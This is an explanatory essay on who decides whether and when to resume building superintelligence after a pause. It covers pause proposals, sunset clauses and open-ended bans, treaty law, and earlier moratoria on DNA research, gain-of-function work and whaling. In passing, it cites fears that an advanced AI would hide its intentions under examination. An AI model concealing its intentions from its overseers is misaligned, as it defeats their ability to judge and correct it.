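# After a Long AI Pause: Who Decides Whether and When to Resume Building Superintelligence

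## The decision that a pause postpones

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. A pause is an enforced or agreed stop, or a strict limit, on developing more capable AI. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for one since 2023, most of them because they fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. After a pause, somebody still has to decide whether to build superintelligence, or the outcome will come about without anyone having chosen it.

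Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Developers train a modern system by having computers adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour rule by rule. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, favours a halt because it would keep companies from building superintelligence "without knowing how to steer it" (*Summary*, 2026).

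Most proposals limit training compute, the number of calculations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says that most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold would allow more powerful models over time. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, called in TIME in March 2023 for lowering the ceiling over the years.

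One argument for stopping is that engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a superhuman system might leave nobody alive to learn. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a good way to check them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Stop AI* that mass unemployment, or power concentrated in authoritarian leaders and AI companies, would justify stopping even without the risk of extinction. In *Stop AI Now*, he compares trying to stop at the last moment to planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is.

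### From six months to no end date

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and laboratories and outside experts were to use it to write shared safety protocols. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, but it did not make ending the pause conditional on meeting that test. The institute conceded in its own FAQ that the governance work the pause was meant to allow would "undoubtedly take longer than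 6 months".

Yudkowsky refused to sign the call for a six-month pause and instead asked in TIME for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from first proposals to its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. The demand for an open-ended pause is therefore about as old as the demand for a six-month one, but it gained more supporters later. That autumn, a group of forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future held a written debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month version. One participant, David Manheim, argued in *What's in a Pause?* for a moratorium that would be indefinite but not permanent.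 Safety experts would help govern it and relax the rules for one type of system at a time.

Later proposals called for longer or open-ended restrictions. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan of October 2024, proposed measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, called for blocking the development of superintelligence. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition, with conditions for lifting it but no date. Two months later Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a halt that would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the US senator wanted an immediate pause and a ban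 on superintelligence.

Some proposals still set a timeline. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040 would spread development over "maybe a decade or so", one of its writers told Axios' *First look* (2026). A working paper of October 2026, which two of its authors discussed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, also proposes about ten years. Its method is to replace the chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones.

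The companies have moved much less. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* He still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes those words in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees with them. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

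### Why a pause is not a choice

Whatever its length, a pause seems to leave the main question open. The argument goes like this.

1. A pause forbids or limits certain work for as long as it stays in force.
2. Whether anyone should ever build superintelligence is a question about what happens after that. People who hope to build it safely in 2045 and people who hope never to build it can sign the same pause, word for word.
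3. A pause does not remove the reasons for building, such as medical and economic gains or the fear that a rival will get there first. Nor does it erase the knowledge of how to train AI systems.
4. So, unless something else removes the option, the choice comes back when the pause ends or comes up for review.
5. It comes back under other conditions. Chips and training methods will probably have improved, alignment research may or may not have succeeded, and rivals may have caught up. Other people may be making the choice, too: a twenty-year pause would outlast every American president who could be in office when it began.
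6. A pause therefore chooses neither building nor renunciation, which is an explicit decision never to build superintelligence. Its value depends in part on whether the later choice is likely to be a better one than people could make today.

Some supporters would be content if the pause never ended, which challenges the idea that a pause is neutral. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, told Alexander that activists like her mostly want a long one. Alignment research might succeed in that time, or effective regulation might arrive, or, if alignment turns out to be impossible, people would at least not die. In that last case, the pause would amount to renouncing superintelligence without saying so. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* calls for stopping the industry's project outright. Its writer used to recommend building a "pause button" but came to think the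 idea's main appeal was that it was hard to object to. Stopping outright is a different demand because it makes the decision that a pause postpones. The terms of a pause are still neutral, whatever its signatories privately hope for.

The more serious dispute is over whether people would get to make the choice again after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that they probably would not. On this view, investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause would break that momentum, and investors would be hard to win back, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. Pausing now would therefore amount to choosing "never", which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But lost investment alone would not make a pause permanent, since better chips would keep lowering the price of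 trying again.

Alexander leaned toward the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten. He expected any pause to be temporary, because governments cannot easily enforce a ban once people can train powerful systems on a laptop. An online calculator gave him a date of 2040 for transformative AI, and the furthest he could delay it by limiting developers' computing power was 2070. These dates come from one person's use of one calculator in 2023, so they are better evidence of what he believed than of how long a ban could last. The two views differ on whether cheaper hardware would weaken a ban faster than lost momentum and habit would entrench it.

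### Four endings

A pause can end in four ways, depending on whether development starts again and whether anybody decided that it should.

| | Somebody decides | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Development starts again | Decision to resume | Lapse or collapse |
| Development does not start again | Renunciation | Abandonment by default |

A decision to resume means that a body with the authority to lift the restriction finds that development has become safe enough and does so. Renunciation also requires a decision, to make the stop permanent.

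A pause lapses when its end date passes and nobody renews it. It collapses when the rule still stands but the parties stop obeying it. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger thinks a pause by the United States alone would lapse after a few months, or a few years with luck, and the race would start again with the hard problems unsolved. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns of collapse, arguing that a freeze fails the moment one party suspects another of cheating. That is too strong as a general rule, since inspections exist to deal with suspicion, but it holds if nobody can verify how capable a rival's systems are, as the paper assumes.

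In the remaining case, no one decides against building superintelligence, but no one ever lifts the pause, so it is never built. This could be called "abandonment by default", though that is not an established term. Matthew Barnett came close to the idea in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the 2023 debate. He saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice, and he noted that it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift earlier bans. Alexander's comparison was to housing in California, which the state has more or less banned through rules that made building a nuisance. Barnett replied that an AI ban is harder to make effective, because a city can block housing while its neighbours build, but a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland.

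The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. A legislature that deliberately lets a pause expire has made a decision, even if it never held a vote. Abandonment by default can't be identified on any particular day, because a pause in year 30 looks the same whether it will last indefinitely or end a year later with a decision to resume.

### Whether the decision can wait

Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten that a six-month pause would only postpone the decision. When it ended, he wrote, "we're more or less where we are right now", or worse off. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, creating a stockpile of unused computing power called a compute overhang. Developers would then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to find faults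 in weaker systems first. And if America paused while China did not, China would catch up.

The Future of Life Institute had already denied the last point, arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That may well be right, but it is an awkward defence because six months is also a short time for solving alignment. Alexander granted that extra time for alignment research and political preparation is a real benefit, but he doubted that people would make much use of it during a pause without a plan.

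The other kinds of pause he described try to fix this, and each includes some idea of when to stop. Under a "surgical" pause, developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then use their lead for safety work. With a two-year lead over China, they would pause for a little under two years. A "regulatory" pause lasts until governments have a working agency to examine new models. A total stop has no such end point, and Alexander found it hard to imagine one lasting more than a few years, or with luck a few decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same challenge in 2026 when he asked Sanders, "Pause to do what?", a question Tech Times UK used as its headline.

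Krueger thinks people need not settle this kind of question before a pause. He compares the situation to a house fire. A family would put the fire out, then check that nothing is still smouldering, assess the damage (including any they caused while fighting the fire), and work out why it started and how to prevent another. They would decide whether to turn the burner back on only after doing all this. One of his reasons is that people with very different hopes for AI can agree to stop it, but would immediately disagree about what should come next. He also thinks that everyone should have a say in that later choice, and that the public will need time to learn enough about AI to take part. He would welcome a plan for what follows the pause, and would worry about the lack of one only if it kept the pause from happening.

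People who share wolajacy's fear oppose a pause because they expect it never to end, and a promise to discuss the ending later does not reassure them.

Still, waiting to set the criteria looks mostly harmless and may even help. Researchers are likely to know more about alignment after ten years of work, and criteria written now could be wrong. Manheim similarly argued in *What's in a Pause?* that technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy, so a moratorium needs a body that can make decisions along the way.

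The comparison with a fire is imperfect because a stove stays cold while the family argues, but a pause can end without anyone deciding to end it. The terms of the pause include a default rule, which determines whether it ends or continues if the deciding body takes no decision. Drafters cannot postpone choosing a default, because leaving it out also has an effect. An ordinary statute with no end date stays in force until a legislature repeals it, so a pause set by such a statute would continue.

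The 2023 letter shows how easily people overlook this. It asked laboratories to pause for at least six months, after which they could resume unless someone persuaded them otherwise. The moratorium it asked governments to impose had no stated length, so a government that followed the wording literally would have passed a ban that lasted until somebody lifted it. The Future of Life Institute gave no reason for the difference. Manheim chose his default openly. He wanted countries to pass laws at once that would ban, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. If diplomats had failed to create the body, the ban would have held. Anthropic's 2026 delay has the opposite default. Training begins in January unless the company itself is dissatisfied with its progress on security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*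 (2026).

The default also determines which side has to win the later argument. If the pause continues by default, those who want to build must gather the votes or signatures to lift it, and a deadlock keeps AI where it is. If the pause expires by default, those who want to extend it must gather that support, and a deadlock restarts the race. In *Stop AI*, Krueger defines stopping AI as "an indefinite global pause", which puts the burden on those who want to resume. He may think it belongs there. But people who join him only to stop the immediate danger, and who plan to argue about resuming later, will already have agreed that the pause continues if that argument ends in deadlock.

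## What happens if no one decides: expiry, renewal and open-ended bans

A pause with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the deciding body renews it, while an open-ended ban continues unless that body lifts it. The two have the same effect at first. But if the parties can't agree when they review the pause, or never hold the review, a pause with a sunset clause ends and an open-ended ban stays in force.

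How often the parties fail to decide depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose five states run a pause together and vote on a proposal to change it or keep it, and each consents independently with a probability of 0.8. If all five must consent, the proposal passes 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If three are enough, it passes 94% of the time.

| | Unanimity needed | Simple majority needed |
|---|---|---|
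| Open-ended ban, vote on lifting it | Ban survives in 67% of cases | Ban survives in 6% |
| Sunset clause, vote on renewing it | Ban lapses in 67% of cases | Ban lapses in 6% |

The 0.8 is an invented number, but the example shows how often a unanimity rule can prevent a decision among states that mostly agree. In 41 of those 67 cases, a single state blocks what the other four want.

The states lean toward lifting the ban in the first row and toward renewing it in the second. The effect of the default is clearer if their wishes stay fixed. If each of the five states is 80% likely to favour lifting the ban, and votes as it prefers, an open-ended ban that only a unanimous vote can lift survives 67% of the time. Under a sunset clause with unanimous renewal, the ban would survive only if all five states wanted to keep it, which happens about once in 3,000 tries. Under simple majority, the default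 makes no difference as long as everyone votes, because at least three states must either want the ban or oppose it. The ban then survives 6% of the time either way. So the default matters most where the rules demand more than a majority, or where states may abstain or stay away.

Real votes would not be independent. Governments would read much the same research and watch the same accidents. If all five always voted alike, they would reach unanimity and a simple majority equally often, 80% of the time. Rivalry would widen the gap between the two voting rules. If exactly one state always objected, and the five took turns, each would still consent 80% of the time, but they would never reach unanimity and would always have a majority. This is somewhat plausible, because a country that leads in AI and a country trying to catch up may want development to restart at different times. States also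 bargain, and a lone objector can demand concessions in return for its consent.

Repeated votes make both sunset pauses and open-ended bans less likely to last. A sunset pause ends the first time its supporters lose a renewal vote. If renewal needs a simple majority and supporters have a 94% chance of winning each vote, the pause would get through ten renewals in a row only 55% of the time. An open-ended ban that can be lifted only by unanimous vote would survive five separate votes only 14% of the time. Both figures treat the votes as independent, which exaggerates the effect, since a government that used its veto last year will probably use it again.

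### When a treaty is silent about its end

Negotiators who cannot agree on an end clause may leave it out, in which case international law provides default rules for ending the treaty. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules for agreements between states. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

Under Article 54, a treaty can end as its own text provides or "at any time by consent of all the parties". A pause treaty with no end clause is therefore an open-ended ban, which stays in force until every party agrees to lift it. In the five-state example, it belongs in the top left cell of the table.

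Article 56 makes it hard for a single state to leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it. Such a treaty "is not subject to denunciation or withdrawal" (denunciation is a formal notice that a state is quitting) unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or a right to withdraw "may be implied by the nature of the treaty". Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

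Article 62 deals with changed circumstances, and it is hard to satisfy. A state can rely on a fundamental change only if all of the following hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties".
- The change would "radically" transform the obligations that the parties still have to perform.
- The change did not result from that state's own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation it owed the parties.

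This test fits an AI pause badly. The best reason to end one would be that researchers had learned how to make superintelligence safe, but states that pause to give researchers time to do this have plainly foreseen that possibility. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks states would most likely meet the test if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. But people who draft AI agreements, including Finke, already worry about this, so a government would struggle to call it unforeseen.

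Two other articles in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also tend to keep a treaty in force. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. Under Article 60, if one state commits a serious breach, the others can terminate the treaty only if they all agree. A single state can still suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a secret attempt to build superintelligence probably would.

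A treaty with no provision for ending it is legally about as hard to end as a pause can be. A government could still break it. But if one party refuses to end the treaty, a government that obeys the law could remain bound by it even when most parties no longer want it.

### How existing treaties handle it

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Their clauses on ending mainly cover how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied state may leave.

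Arms control treaties vary in how long they last. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 ran for 15 years, after which the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a five-year extension. The Biological Weapons Convention is unlimited. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no automatic expiry, but after about 14 years any signatory could give notice without stating a reason, and the treaty would end for everybody within two years. From then on, it could last only as long as every member wanted to keep it. If each of five states independently had a 0.8 probability of wanting to stay, such a treaty would have a 33% chance of surviving a review, the same as a treaty with a sunset clause and unanimous renewal.

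These treaties lack criteria for completion for a fairly obvious reason. Governments that banned biological weapons did not plan to lift the ban once someone developed a safe version. But many supporters of an AI pause hope for a safe superintelligence, and a treaty that reflects their hope would need such criteria, which Finke found in none of the agreements he examined.

### Two bills in the US Congress

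A national law raises the same problem in a simpler form, since a legislature can repeal it. Two US bills from 2026 would stop some AI activity until certain conditions are met, and neither has an end date.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, counts this as one version of an AI pause, because developers need these buildings to train the most advanced models. He opposes the moratorium and expects it would crash the AI market.

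Under the bill, work on data centres "may not commence or proceed until" Congress has passed laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that policies prevent AI from displacing workers. The laws must also ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that affected communities can reject them. At least one of these laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium.

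That last requirement has nearly all the legal effect. If Congress passed every law on the list but left out the terminating provision, the moratorium would continue. The list also doesn't protect the moratorium from a hostile majority. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without achieving anything on the list. The list does show voters what the sponsors want in return for ending the moratorium.

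The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries that lack comparable laws. The end clause covers only the moratorium on construction, so the export ban would remain after American companies started building again.

*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, describes the measure as "a temporary prohibition" that would last until Congress passes comprehensive legislation. It is temporary only in that Congress could end it. Congress has so far done little to regulate AI, and it would have to agree on jobs, energy and AI safety together, so the moratorium could last a long time. The bill would first have to pass, and WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

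In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something closer to a pause on AI development itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, describes two defaults. The bill would ban superintelligence with no provision for lifting the ban, and it would pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator "is up and running" and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.

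Here an agency, rather than Congress, controls when the pause ends. If Congress failed to fund the agency, or the agency's head never finished the rules, the pause would continue without a vote to extend it. An agency eager to restart development could instead write weak rules quickly, because the condition requires only that rules exist and sets no standard for how safe AI has to be under them.

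The permanent ban would also restrict what developers could build after the regulator lifted the pause. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans. Development could therefore resume only up to roughly human level, unless a later Congress repealed the ban. The bill itself faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

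### Would people let a pause expire?

A sunset clause helps those who want to resume only if the people in charge let the ban expire. Barnett argued in 2023 that they might well not, and put the probability that society would impose an indefinite ban at 10% to 50%. By an indefinite ban he meant legal restrictions that have no fixed and predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever, and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation. By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour for under $25 per hour of equivalent human thinking.

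The definition is broader than the word "indefinite" suggests. It includes a ban with no end date that delayed AI by 12 years and then ended with a decision to resume. The probability of abandonment by default must therefore be lower than his estimate. The estimate is also one person's judgement, and its wide range includes both low probabilities and even odds.

Barnett saw three ways governments could halt advanced AI indefinitely. They could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody can build advanced AI even though it remains legal. A sunset clause does not prevent the last of these. If developers need a licence for each new system, a regulator can prolong the halt by repeatedly refusing to grant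 one, without a renewal vote.

Barnett expected an extension partly because he knew of no method that could strictly prove a new AI system safe. Many people fear that an advanced system would hide its intentions even under close examination. If regulators demanded proof of safety, he did not expect developers to provide it within six months, and he doubted that they could within decades or even centuries without a huge breakthrough in interpretability (research into what goes on inside an AI model). The reason for the pause would therefore remain as the end date approached. Fear of a sudden jump in abilities after a long stop would make people even more hesitant to resume. Others could support an extension for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

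Much of this depends on the word "prove". Regulators license aircraft and medicines on strong evidence rather than strict proof, and a pause could have a similar test. Barnett would be right about a law that required certainty, but he did not show that legislators would choose one. He also used "by default" to mean what he expected people to do, not what would happen under the law if no one decided. For example, under a sunset clause that required unanimous renewal, one party that was not afraid of resuming could let the pause expire even if most of the others were.

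Some critics who replied in the comments on Barnett's essay accepted part of his prediction. Manheim wanted to keep strict limits on any system that developers had not rigorously shown to be safe, and on this view a long extension would mean the rule was working. Barnett answered that he had no objection to good permanent regulation, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends.

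Another commenter expected that as the ability to build advanced AI spread to the most permissive countries, governments elsewhere would feel pressure to lift their pauses and compete, rather than extend them. Barnett had claimed that a ban lasting many decades would probably require a global police state. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that, if so, people and governments would almost certainly choose to end the pause instead. He also thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause came from outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Barnett doubted that a ban could last many decades without a world government, so he and his critics were closer on this than they seemed. He thought it plausible that a pause would overrun its end date by years, and considered a permanent one possible but not very likely.

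He also qualified the claim when the commenter challenged it, saying he had called it only somewhat plausible, not very likely, that a short pause would become indefinite. This claim is easier to defend but gives him a weaker argument against a short pause with a firm end date.

One part of his argument finds support in later writing by Finke, who warns that someone might spend resources on keeping an agreement in place even after safe and beneficial development had become possible. Finke also expects lobbying from the other side, with companies trying to meet the formal conditions for resuming regardless of what those conditions are for. In the five-state example, the campaigns' relative strength matters less than which one needs only a single veto.

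Some of today's advocates openly want the kind of indefinite pause Barnett warned about. In *What happens after we stop AI*, Krueger wants people to use such a pause to reckon with how humanity came so close to eliminating itself. The bills in Congress also partly fit Barnett's description, because a "temporary" moratorium without an end date has no predictable expiry. Whether it would delay advanced AI by ten years is a separate question.

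### Finke's five-year deadline

Finke tries to keep a pause from ending too early or lasting too long by giving the parties a deadline for setting the conditions for relaxing it. He assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO that immediately caps the computing power used to train an AI. During the first five years, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose these conditions, each of which would raise the cap once developers or governments met it. The conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them.

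Finke borrows the sequence of the ozone treaties but partly reverses it. In 1985, governments committed themselves to research on the ozone layer before they knew which restrictions they needed, and they added binding limits two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the restrictions should come first and the conditions for loosening them later. Setting the conditions later would also let people see how safety research goes under the cap before they decide how much progress to demand.

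Under Finke's proposal, if the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not say what happens if they can't agree on which to do. But he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", and extending it takes agreement, so the natural reading is that this is a sunset clause and a deadlock ends the cap. He does not provide for a second extension, so the same problem would return in year seven.

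This default gives more bargaining power to the least cautious signatory. A government that wants the cap gone can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. More worried governments would have to accept weaker conditions than they think safe, or lose the cap altogether. If the parties do agree on conditions, the cap would stay until somebody met them, and the burden would fall on those who want to resume. A government that expects the conditions to be hard to meet therefore has a strong reason to block agreement. Finke requires the parties' consent because he worries that an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that are too lax or too strict. That is reasonable, but under his default, requiring consent protects better against conditions that are too strict than against those that are too lax.

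If five states each have an 80% chance of consenting, all five would accept the conditions 33% of the time. They would fail to accept them but agree on an extension 22% of the time, and in the remaining 45% the cap would lapse after five years. Finke's agreement would have 33 members, China and the 32 NATO states, so unanimity would be practically impossible if each had an 80% chance of consenting. Even if each had a 99% chance, all 33 would consent only 72% of the time.

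If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. If that group were two countries, presumably the United States and China, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, both would agree 64% of the time. The other 31 governments would then have no vote on the conditions.

The drafters could also reverse the default so that the cap stays in force during a deadlock. A reckless government could then no longer end the cap by refusing to agree, but any cautious government among the 33 could prolong it indefinitely. Finke expects states to prefer agreements with a plausible way out, because their view of AI may change quickly. Some might therefore not sign a cap on these terms.

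## How earlier moratoria ended, or did not

Scientists and governments have stopped other risky activities before, so there is some record of how default rules and voting rules work in practice. In his 2023 essay, Barnett divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, and those that became indefinite bans, such as those on human cloning. He also put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in the second group, though the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned tests above ground. Six cases, including three of Barnett's, give a rough test of his division.

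### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

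The letter set no end date for the pause. Scientists were to hold off until they understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to contain the new molecules. The pause was voluntary, so it would last only as long as scientists chose to respect it. Berg's group also proposed an international meeting for early the next year, which set a time and place for deciding whether to resume.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that the most hazardous experiments should wait. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. NIH's *Request for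 Comment* (2026) proposes a broader policy to replace them.

The people who judged whether the precautions were adequate wanted to do the experiments, which probably helps explain the speed. But outsiders reached a similar answer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier work. In 1976 the city council halted that work for three months, later extended the halt, and asked a panel of residents from outside the field to study the issue. The panel recommended going ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977.

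### Gain-of-function research, paused twice

Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus or other agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Researchers do these experiments to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who were already funded to pause voluntarily.

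The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for this research. As in the bill by Sanders and Casar, the only condition was that rules exist. Advisers debated the risks for more than two years. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review process had to include, and in December the health department adopted one. The NIH then ended the pause after just over three years and added an extra layer of review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

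The second pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump instead told officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federally funded work "at least until the completion of" the revised or replacement policy.

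This is an open-ended ban with a deadline for officials. They missed the deadline, 2 September 2025, and the order had no provision for what would happen if they did. A former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The suspension continued by default, so the delay burdened the researchers rather than the officials.

In the meantime, the NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspended the rest. The order left room for exceptions, but NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ruled out requests for them. By the end of July the agency had suspended dozens of grants, according to a letter from ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, on behalf of 40 organisations. The signatories called some of the work "long recognized as essential to public health". They speak for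 the people who lost the money, so their view of its value should be discounted somewhat, but their complaint shows that the order affected more than a few notorious experiments.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, about ten and a half months late. It keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up a new review body. The body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation would come in mid-November.

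NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end as soon as the guidance and the review body exist. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. By then, some had been waiting more than 14 months.

Many suspended projects may never restart with federal money. Under the 2026 policy, agencies may not fund "dangerous" experiments, a rule that the NIH's director described in NIH's *Announcement* (2026) as "for the first time, an explicit prohibition". They may fund "potential" cases after the review body has checked that they are not in the prohibited category. That category has grown since 2025, so some projects that were only suspended may now be prohibited. Trump's order covered research that seeks or achieves certain outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible.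 The 2026 policy adds research with "a substantial risk" of achieving them, and it extends one of the outcomes from human hosts to animals and plants.

The prohibition has no end date. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the prohibition continues if a review changes nothing. It does not cover privately funded work, and officials have so far only promised to explore how to restrict such work.

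Barnett put the 2014 pause among those soon lifted, which was correct when he wrote. But less than eight years after the NIH lifted it, another administration paused much the same research, and later turned part of that second pause into a ban. Which of his two groups a moratorium belongs in can therefore depend on when it is classified.

### Commercial whaling

In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The editorial *Whither Whaling?* recounts that the International Whaling Commission, then made up of 14 governments, declined because it thought regulating each species and stock was more practical. Many more countries had joined by 1982, when the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits to zero from 1986.

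The whaling convention requires three-fourths of the votes cast to impose or lift a moratorium, while a simple majority is enough for most other decisions (*Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946, Overheid.nl). Abstentions do not count, so the 1982 moratorium needed 24 of 32 votes, and it received 25. Just over a quarter of the voting members could have blocked a ban before then, and the same share can now stop it from being lifted.

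Under the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the catch limits for 1986 "and thereafter shall be zero". The Commission also promised to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits. The limits would stay at zero unless the Commission agreed to change them, although people sometimes describe the moratorium as temporary because of the 1990 date.

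The test for resuming whaling was at first scientific. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) recalls that members adopted the moratorium because the earlier rules "proved to be deficient in several important respects". Their scientists spent more than eight years developing a better way to calculate safe catches, called the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission endorsed in 1994. But the Commission had also agreed that whaling could not resume until an inspection and observation scheme existed, according to its page *The 'moratorium'*. Negotiations over that scheme reached an impasse in 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), and the moratorium remained in place.

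Whaling countries could fairly complain that a new condition had been added for ending the moratorium, since the 1982 text included an assessment and new catch limits but no inspection scheme. Requiring inspection was still reasonable, because a safe limit is useless if whalers secretly exceed it, as Soviet fleets had done for decades.

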